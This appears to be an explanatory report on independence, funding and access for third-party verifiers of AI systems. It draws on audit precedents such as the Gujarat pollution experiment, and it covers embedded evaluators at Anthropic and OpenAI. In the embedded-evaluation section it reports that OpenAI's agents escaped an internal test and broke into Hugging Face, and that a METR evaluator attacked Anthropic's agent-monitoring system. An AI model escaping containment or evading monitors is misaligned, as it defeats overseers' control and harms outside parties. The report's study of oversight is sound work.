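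The international code of ethics for accountants distinguishes two kinds of independence. A verifier has independence of mind if nothing compromises its professional judgement, and independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts wouldn't suspect that its judgement was compromised. A scrupulous statistician whose husband is the developer's finance director may have independence of mind but doesn't appear independent. A statistician who is privately determined to show that AI saves lives lacks independence of mind, even if they have no ties to anyone and so appear independent. Schemes mostly regulate independence in appearance because nobody can inspect a verifier's mind.

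The code also lists five threats to independence.

| Threat | How it arises | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The verifier gains from a particular finding | The developer provides 40% of the verifier's income |
| Self-review | The verifier judges its own earlier work | The verifier's consultants helped set the tool's alarm threshold |
| Advocacy | The verifier promotes one side's position | Its director has urged legislators to approve the tool |
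| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the verifier too trusting | Its lead statistician has worked with the developer's staff for eight years |
| Intimidation | Someone puts pressure on the verifier | The developer threatens to sue over an unfavourable report |

A verifier can also be biased against the developer, for instance if it campaigns against AI in medicine. Kalkar and colleagues say that neutral evaluators may hold views about AI, as long as those views don't determine the findings in advance. They add that bias can unintentionally influence which evidence an expert notices, so forensic science had to develop safeguards even for well-meaning people.

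### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers divide independence differently. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, has three kinds:

- Technical independence means that the people who check the system didn't develop it and form their own understanding of the problem. A verifier that grades the tool with the same AI model the tool runs on would fall short here.
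- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's permission.
- Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control the verifier's budget, and so can't stop the work by cutting off the money.

A verifier can have two of these kinds of independence and lack the third. Suppose a university team counts adverse events from the hospital's raw records, and a public grant pays for its work. The team is technically and financially independent. But if its contract lets the developer choose which wards it visits, the developer can send it to the two wards where the tool works best. A commercial firm might be free to visit any ward and publish what it likes, but still depend on the developer for next year's contract.

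People who praise a verifier's independence often mean only one kind of independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) and says that they can add "robust methodological independence". An assessor could have that kind of independence even if the developer chose it, set its deadline and paid it. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) asks instead whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the assessor examines, what questions it asks and how much it discloses. Laws such as California's SB 813, which requires designated verifiers to demonstrate independence, can be ambiguous in the same way unless their rules specify which kind is required.

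A third classification groups inspection bodies by their connection to what they inspect. Under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, a Type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the items it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit of an organisation involved in any of these activities, and it inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body also belongs to such an organisation but may inspect for outsiders too. A unit of the hospital that inspects only the hospital's own equipment could be Type B, whereas a software company that inspects its own warning tool and also sells inspections of similar tools would be Type C.

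The manufacturer of an item can choose and pay a Type A inspector, so Type A status does not guarantee full independence. A large experiment in India tested how much this arrangement matters.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

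The scheme had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could not do consulting work for factories they audited. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

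The regulator, the auditors and the factories nonetheless all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid an average of 24,000 (about $510 at the time) for an audit, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report what happened when they and the regulator changed the terms. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new rules had four parts:

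1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool of research money paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the "back-checks".
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

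Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which look less suspicious than very low ones. A companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that 73% of the auditors' soot and dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks at the same group of factories. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%.

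The same auditors behaved differently under the two sets of rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the factories under the new rules.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, presumably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The size of the average fall also depends on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the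 fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

#### Which part did the work?

The experiment can't show which parts of the new rules mattered, because every factory under those rules got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would work alone. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, factories could still choose whom to hire, so auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid the old price wouldn't have enough money to do the work.

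There is some evidence that the bonuses helped. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules, but not at the others. This evidence is weaker than the main result because something else might have changed at the same time. Still, it would be a mistake to expect an AI scheme that copies only the central pool to cut false reports by 80%.

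#### Could it work for AI?

Back-checks depend on being able to repeat a measurement cheaply. A second team can't cheaply rerun the hospital's year-long trial, but it can reread the patient records, and it can rerun the statistical analysis in a few days. Suppose the verifier quietly leaves out 20 adverse events among patients who had the tool. A second team that rereads a random fifth of those patients' records can expect to find 4 of the events, and would miss all 20 only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). Rereading is less useful for a finding about a rare catastrophe, since there may be no events to count.

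In Gujarat, the reports also mattered because a regulator acted on them. If hospitals bought warning tools without reading the verifier's findings, the developer would have little reason to improve its tool, even if the findings were honest.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform added a modest cost of about $580 per factory per year, including $180 for back-checks. They tentatively value the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per factory, but consider this estimate too uncertain to show that the reform was worthwhile overall. The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors with factories without input from officials, and the factories pay a fixed fee.

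### Credit ratings and car exhausts

Before 2008, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could try another. Many of these securities were collateralised debt obligations, which are shares in the repayments on a bundle of loans. By mid-2009, Standard & Poor's had downgraded 80% of those it had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 to speculative grades, according to an IMF finding cited in a draft of the Gujarat paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012).

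That figure alone doesn't prove that the agencies were lenient, since honest analysts also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Two studies make leniency a more likely explanation. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

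Drivers also shop for lenient inspectors. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. In California, Hubbard (2002) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Neither study was an experiment, so the garages may have differed in other ways. But the results are what one would expect if drivers care more about getting a certificate than about clean exhaust.

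Governments that want a large, competitive market in AI assurance should be cautious. Competition rewards accurate verifiers when customers want accuracy, but each additional verifier also gives a developer that just wants a pass one more place to try.

### Five ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | It needs no new institutions | The developer can shop for leniency | Most outside evaluation of AI today |
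| The developer pays, but an outside body assigns | The developer can't shop around | Someone has to set adequate fees | Gujarat's audits since 2015 |
| A levy funds a pool | No verifier depends on one developer's payments | It needs a law and a trustworthy administrator | Drug companies' fees for FDA reviews |
| The state tests | The tester needs no repeat business | Politicians may interfere, and staff may be scarce | Gujarat's own factory inspections |
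| Insurers or buyers pay | The payer wants to know about at least some risks | The payer may ignore effects on other people | Credit ratings sold to investors |

When the developer chooses and pays the verifier, the contract can still limit some of the developer's power. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and disclosure of any financial relationship between company and auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Disclosure helps readers discount a report, but doesn't make it more accurate. If a hospital learns that the developer provides 40% of the verifier's income, it still doesn't know how many events the verifier left out.

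State testing isn't necessarily more effective, even though government inspectors have no client to please. During the Gujarat experiment, the regulator also increased its own inspections of a random set of factories from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues report that inspectors issued more citations at these factories but rarely imposed costlier penalties, and that pollution didn't fall significantly. They suggest that the regulator may already have known about most of the worst polluters.

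Insurers want accurate information about whatever they have to pay for. A liability insurer pays when a false alarm harms a patient and the family sues, so it has good reason to pay for checks on the safeguards. It gains little when the tool prevents a cardiac arrest that nobody would have sued over. A verifier working for that insurer would therefore concentrate on the harm the tool causes and might never measure its net benefit. The insurer also has no stake if its policies exclude AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests about such exclusions.

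Buyers have a broader interest in whether the tool works, but each would rather someone else paid to find out. If ten hospitals need the same evidence and one buys it, the other nine can read the report for free. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until about 1970, and a common explanation for why they stopped is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share the ratings.

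The second arrangement looks like the best place to start for products like the warning tool, because hospitals could set it up without a new law. A group of hospitals could agree to consider only tools whose developers pay the group a fixed fee in advance. The group would then pick a qualified verifier by lottery and pay a second team to reread a sample of the records. It would be better for a medical society or university to run the lottery, since hospitals also have a stake in the result.

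### The pooled fund

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for paying AI verifiers through a levy. It would work as follows:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees in advance. A company whose systems need more work pays more. The developers of the most capable models pay first, and companies that use AI join as the scheme expands to cover them.
2. An oversight body decides which verifiers are competent for which kinds of work. It does no evaluations itself.
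3. A fund administrator collects the fees. It belongs to the oversight body but has separate governors, and neither AI companies nor verifiers may be among them. A publicly accountable body approves its budget, and an outside auditor checks its accounts each year.
4. The administrator divides the money among five accounts, which pay for verification, a reserve for retests and incidents, shared methods and new verifiers, public reporting, and running costs. Neither the companies nor the original verifier can veto a retest.
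5. Qualified verifiers bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. An independent committee oversees the choice, and compares prices only among bids that meet the requirements for expertise and security.
6. The company can object that a verifier has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a different one.
7. The administrator pays at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final report. The verifier earns nothing extra for a favourable finding or for discovering more failures.

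The administrator never sees the findings, because knowing them might influence whom it hires next. The oversight body sees them and reviews the quality of the work.

Each of the proposal's precedents resembles part of this fund.

| Precedent | Who pays | What the money buys | How it differs from the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | Oversight of auditors | Companies still choose and pay their own auditors |
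| US drug review fees, since 1992 | Drug companies | The FDA's review of their drugs | A government agency does the review |
| "Skilled person" reviews for Britain's financial regulator | The firm under review | An expert report that the regulator requires | The firm sometimes appoints the expert |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | Rulings on appeals about deleted posts and similar decisions | It depends on Meta to add more money |
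| International Accord on factory safety | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Safety programmes for textile workers | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | Research on air pollution | It funds research rather than checks on products |

None of these schemes uses a compulsory industry levy to hire competing private verifiers. The Gujarat experiment, which isn't one of the listed schemes, comes closer because an outside party chose the auditors and paid them from a pool. But the pool was research money, and the researchers chose auditors at random instead of inviting bids.

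Bidding is useful where jobs require different expertise, but it gives the committee discretion that developers will try to influence. The committee could use the bids only to decide who is qualified, then draw lots among those verifiers at a fixed price. This would still match skills to jobs and would remove most of the reason to lobby the committee. The proposal already allows for rotation when several verifiers qualify, which would have some of the same effect.

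Nobody has tested the fund on AI, and Kalkar and colleagues don't estimate its cost or the size of the fees. Pooling the money also may not end the influence of the largest payers. If three developers provided most of it, they could threaten to fight the fees in court or lobby legislators to reduce them, which would put every verifier's income at risk. The fees that drug companies pay the American FDA show how this might happen. Congress has to renew them every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first. A large reserve and fees fixed for many years would reduce the danger.

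The oversight body might also be tempted to keep weak verifiers on its list so that its fund has enough verifiers to hire. Having separate governors for the fund and the oversight body offers some protection, but separating the two completely would offer more.

### Do outsiders know enough?

NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may be more forgiving of their own systems than outsiders would be. But developers understand their systems better than any outsider, and a poor independent check could be worse than leaving the checking to them. NTIA accepted that internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones, and reported the concern that companies forced to publish their self-assessments would examine themselves less honestly.

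The objection is persuasive for questions about how a model works inside, but much less so for questions about what happened to patients. Counting cardiac arrests and comparing wards requires doctors, statisticians and people who know how hospitals run, many of whom have never worked for an AI company. The developer can explain how the tool produces its warnings without deciding which collapses count as events.

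Some jobs need both kinds of knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors, and Kalkar and colleagues would allow this if one lead organisation remained accountable. Without one accountable organisation, the statisticians and the software experts could blame each other for a mistake.

### A small and sociable profession

Few people can test the most capable AI models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build those models or have friends there. Kalkar and colleagues quote a description of "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the companies' employees. They worry about a "monoculture" in which everyone has the same ideas about which risks matter. Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, as Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to allow in September 2026, face the same familiarity threat every day.

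Some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results give some reason for optimism, since the same firms reported much more truthfully once their terms changed. But the experiment also assigned auditors at random to factories they hadn't chosen to work with, so it doesn't show that better pay and back-checks can overcome a long-standing relationship between auditor and client.

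Verifiers with no financial ties to the developer can still share assumptions that lead them to miss the same harm, as two teams of former AI researchers might. Adding people with different backgrounds, such as nurses and patients, addresses this better than checking a team's finances. Kalkar and colleagues similarly recommend including people with local knowledge of the setting and the communities the system affects.

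### Public money and political pressure

A verifier independent of developers may still depend on politicians. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) says that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to cut off access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, days after its release. Anthropic disputed that the technique behind the order was dangerous, and the article says the government had shown almost none of its evidence. The government had both judged the danger and decided how to respond, and outsiders had no neutral finding to consult.

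That is a reason to separate testing from enforcement, but not to reject public money. Courts and universities take public money and still rule against governments or criticise them, helped by secure terms and budgets that ministers can't easily change. A public verifier would need similar protection. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body outside government might also escape the salary caps that make it hard for agencies to hire experts. Public money can also pay for private assessors. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office and member states to fund a market in third-party assessments with grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing capacity.

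### Can reputation keep verifiers honest?

The risk to a verifier's reputation discourages false reports only if the people who choose the verifier want the truth. Financial auditors and rating agencies have often relied on the argument that the market will punish verifiers who sell false reports. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency was more valuable than one for accuracy. Many of the auditors the regulator rated most highly had cut back their audit work or given it up for consulting, and they told Duflo and colleagues that they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

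Reputation can help keep a verifier honest if false reports are likely to be exposed. Suppose a verifier expects $300,000 of future work from a developer if it delivers a favorable report, and would lose $3 million of business if the report were exposed as false. Purely as a matter of money, lying pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. If only 1 false report in 100 is exposed, the expected loss from lying is $30,000, which is too small to deter it. If an overseer checks a random fifth of all reports, and each check reliably exposes a false one, the expected loss rises to $600,000, while the gain is still at most $300,000.

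Assigning verifiers at random reduces what they gain from lying, because a developer can't reward a favorable report with more work. Fewer back-checks are then needed to deter lying, which is one reason to use both measures. To keep the gain from lying small, a scheme should also ignore a verifier's good reputation among developers when deciding whom to approve.

### Selling advice and changing jobs

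A verifier that also sells advice faces two of the threats in the table. It may judge a client leniently to win consulting work, and it may later have to evaluate a product it helped to repair. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

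The ban shouldn't stop a verifier from explaining a failure. The verifier can report that nurses ignored warnings during shift changes, and say what evidence would show that the developer had fixed the problem, as the proposal suggests. It shouldn't charge the developer for redesigning the warnings and then return to test them.

Gujarat already banned auditors from consulting for the factories they audited and limited them to three consecutive years at each factory, yet 29% of readings still falsely showed compliance. A factory could still reward an auditor with next year's audit. Restrictions on consulting are worth having, but the audit contract itself is a stronger incentive to misreport.

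Staff who hope to work for the developer have a similar conflict. An evaluator who expects to earn twice as much there next year may not want to embarrass a future employer. Former employees of the developer may have to judge their own or their friends' work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. Sarbanes-Oxley offers a model. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

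Long cooling-off periods could leave a small profession short of people. A rule that applies only to work on the person's former employer would mostly avoid this shortage. Someone who leaves one AI company could evaluate another company's products at once, but would wait, say, two years before evaluating the old employer's. Shares in the old employer are a separate problem, because the findings may affect their value long after the two years end. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators stand aside if they or close relatives directly hold shares in the company.

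### Checking the verifiers

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke a verifier's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, recommends that such overseers regularly assess verifiers' competence, publish a register of members, take complaints from the public and whistleblowers, organise peer review and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. Verifiers would also carry insurance against claims for negligent work once insurers offer suitable policies.

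Most of these checks can catch an incompetent verifier more easily than a lenient one. A well-qualified verifier can still skew a finding in the developer's favor, and the developer won't complain. Peer reviewers may also be lenient if they expect the same colleagues to review them next year. The overseer therefore needs to examine some of the findings directly. Kalkar and colleagues would have it review a mix of randomly selected jobs, high-stakes jobs and jobs that have prompted credible complaints. A verifier whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would bar it from new work.

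Random selection is essential to that mixture. If the overseer looked only at cases with complaints, a verifier could avoid scrutiny by pleasing every developer. The scheme should also publish how often back-checks confirm each verifier's findings. A low failure rate is hard to interpret because the products may be good, but if a second team keeps finding events the verifier missed, that is a clear warning about the verifier's work.

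The overseer can also plant errors. *But who will monitor the monitor?* (Rahman 2012) describes testing a supervisor by secretly changing what it is supposed to observe. For instance, an employer could add $20 to a cash register and see whether anyone reports the surplus. Duflo and colleagues thought this impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to encourage some factories to pollute more. It would be easier at the hospital, where the overseer could slip 50 invented patient histories, including 10 clear adverse events, into the records that the verifier classifies, and remove them before anyone calculates the results. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar, based on the hidden proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use.

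With planted cases, the overseer already knows the right answers, so it doesn't have to trust a second verifier as it does with back-checks. Planted cases also make the overseer easier to check. If it publishes the cases and each verifier's answers afterwards, any doctor can see whether the 10 events were clear and whether the overseer treated all the verifiers alike.

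## What the verifier must be able to see, test and publish

Suppose a university team is chosen by lottery to check the hospital's warning tool, and a public fund pays the team. It still needs a log of which version ran each night, a working copy of the tool, enough time to test it, and permission to publish the results. The developer controls all of these, so it can refuse them or grant them too late to be useful.

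METR is in much the same position. Donations fund METR, so no AI company can cut its budget, but it relies on AI companies for access to their models and for the tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model) it uses in evaluations. A company that disliked METR's findings could withhold both, leaving METR unable to test that company's models.

Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have limited evaluators' access to model details and demanded results at very short notice. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers of the resulting reports often can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding.

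### Evidence the developer doesn't hold

Even a fully cooperative developer couldn't hand over all the evidence about outcomes. The hospital holds much of it, and some facts, such as when a nurse first noticed a patient getting worse, may not be recorded anywhere.

When two organisations share the evidence, either can leave the verifier waiting for the other to provide it. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its algorithmic system, but the agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests. The agency failed to supply credible, complete data in time, which impeded later audits.

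A hospital can avoid the same trouble by writing the verifier's access into the purchase contract, while the developer still wants the sale. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and legally require developers to share what they know with whoever verifies a deployed system.

To judge outcomes, the verifier needs little more from the developer than a reliable version history and a record of every warning. It needs far more access to check claims about how a model behaves inside the company that built it.

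### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should have in an audit of a leading AI developer. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system, if the company's information is right | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
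| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Stronger conclusions about the whole company, but not that deception is impossible | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to expose what a company might try to hide | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

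Suppose the developer of the warning tool claims that it never trained the model on the records it later used for testing. An auditor at the lowest level might read the developer's list of training data. One level up, the auditor might also interview the engineers and inspect the stored data. To reach the top level, the auditor would have to rule out a second data store that nobody mentioned, which is much harder than checking the first.

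Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable AI generally. That is a modest standard, and AAL-1 findings depend on the company having told the truth.

The levels concern safety and security at developers, but a scheme could similarly grade evidence about patient outcomes by how little room it leaves a hospital to mislead. The verifier might accept the hospital's own total at the lowest grade, reread a sample of the records behind it at the second, and at the third draw the records directly from the hospital's system and compare them with the official register of deaths.

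### Making it costly to withhold evidence

If a verifier can report only on what it has seen, a developer with something to hide has an incentive to show it less. Kalkar and colleagues quote a description of such reviews as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" and propose three safeguards.

The verifier writes and records a plan before testing begins. The plan names the question, the system version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. An oversight body checks that the requests for information are proportionate. Recording the plan early helps with statistics and also with access, because the developer can more easily dismiss a request for warning logs as an unfocused search for faults if the verifier makes it only after seeing disappointing results.

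The verifier may change the plan, since a plan can't foresee everything, but must document and justify the changes. The report then separates the results of planned tests from those of later exploration.

If the developer objects to a request, it must propose an alternative, such as letting the verifier read the logs in a secure room instead of copying them. If the two can't agree, an impartial arbitration authority makes a final and binding decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms can similarly ask to amend researchers' data requests, but must suggest other ways to meet them.

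Arbitration needs a deadline, which the proposal doesn't specify. If a case takes three months and the developer updates its model every two months, the developer can lose the case without ever having to show the disputed version. The time limit on any provisional approval should therefore keep running during arbitration.

The third safeguard allows a verifier to find that the evidence is insufficient. The verifier would report what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess because information was missing, so a developer couldn't earn a pass by withholding data.

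The amount of missing data that should prevent a favourable finding depends on why the data are missing. Suppose the hospital treats 10,000 patients with the tool, and the verifier gets outcome records for 9,500 of them. It counts 160 serious adverse events, a rate of 1.7%, against 2% under ordinary care. If the other 500 patients had 40 events, the overall rate would also be 2%, and the tool would show no benefit. The rate among the missing patients would then be 8%, almost five times the rate among the rest. That is very unlikely if a server fault lost records at random, but quite possible if the missing patients are those the hospital transferred elsewhere in an emergency.

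Even with this rule, a developer that expects to fail has a reason to withhold data, because "insufficient evidence" sounds better than "harmful". The verifier should therefore say who held the missing evidence and whether they refused to release it. If a hospital never recorded when nurses noticed a problem, nobody is hiding that evidence. But a developer that has the logs and won't release them gives buyers a reason to suspect that they show harm. If buyers act on that suspicion, developers with good results will want to release their logs.

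### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Most outside testing of the leading models has been remote. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, explain, evaluators have typically sent questions to a model through an external connection and studied the answers. This shows them little about how a company uses the model internally or whether its safeguards work there. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often received only the final version, shortly before release. Testing that version could not have caught the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose earlier in development. (Apollo does this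 kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access to the company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model involved, and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

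In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic pays for the work, though it says that pooled or government money would be better, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's arrangement is hard to reconcile with that.

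The October update also announced access for METR, on much better terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices. The journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) quotes the conditions, in which Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

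| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce staff for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who approach it and aren't on an approved list |
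| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential or non-public information, though Apollo's terms rule out removing a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Other limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the content | Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI; Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

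Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace, and approves the staff. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI has fallen far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Employees can tell assessors what they have failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

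OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less to rely on, even though Goodfire will publish some of its findings.

#### The dispute over publishing

Kalkar and colleagues warned that tensions over publication were already threatening the independence of embedded evaluations. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto or redact METR's reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under those terms when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that one review, but published reviews can't show how often a veto matters, because the public may never learn that a vetoed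 review existed.

After giving up the veto, Anthropic still limited the evidence METR could show. In November, it published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although three weeks earlier it had described only narrow categories of information that it could redact.

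METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that wasn't independent of Anthropic would probably have left out the second point.

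In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders need to see the evidence as well as the verdict, because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can keep a client's invoices private because other accountants know what a proper audit involves. AI evaluators are still inventing their methods, and outsiders can't criticise those methods without seeing the evidence.

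The argument is persuasive, but some secrecy is justified. Details of a model's design might help a rival or a criminal, and publishing them can't be undone. Charnock and colleagues suggest a workable compromise in which evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

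Someone also has to settle arguments about what counts as sensitive. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. This is better than no appeal, but the people deciding still belong to the organisation under review. An outside arbitrator, of the kind Kalkar and colleagues propose for disputes over access, would be more credible.

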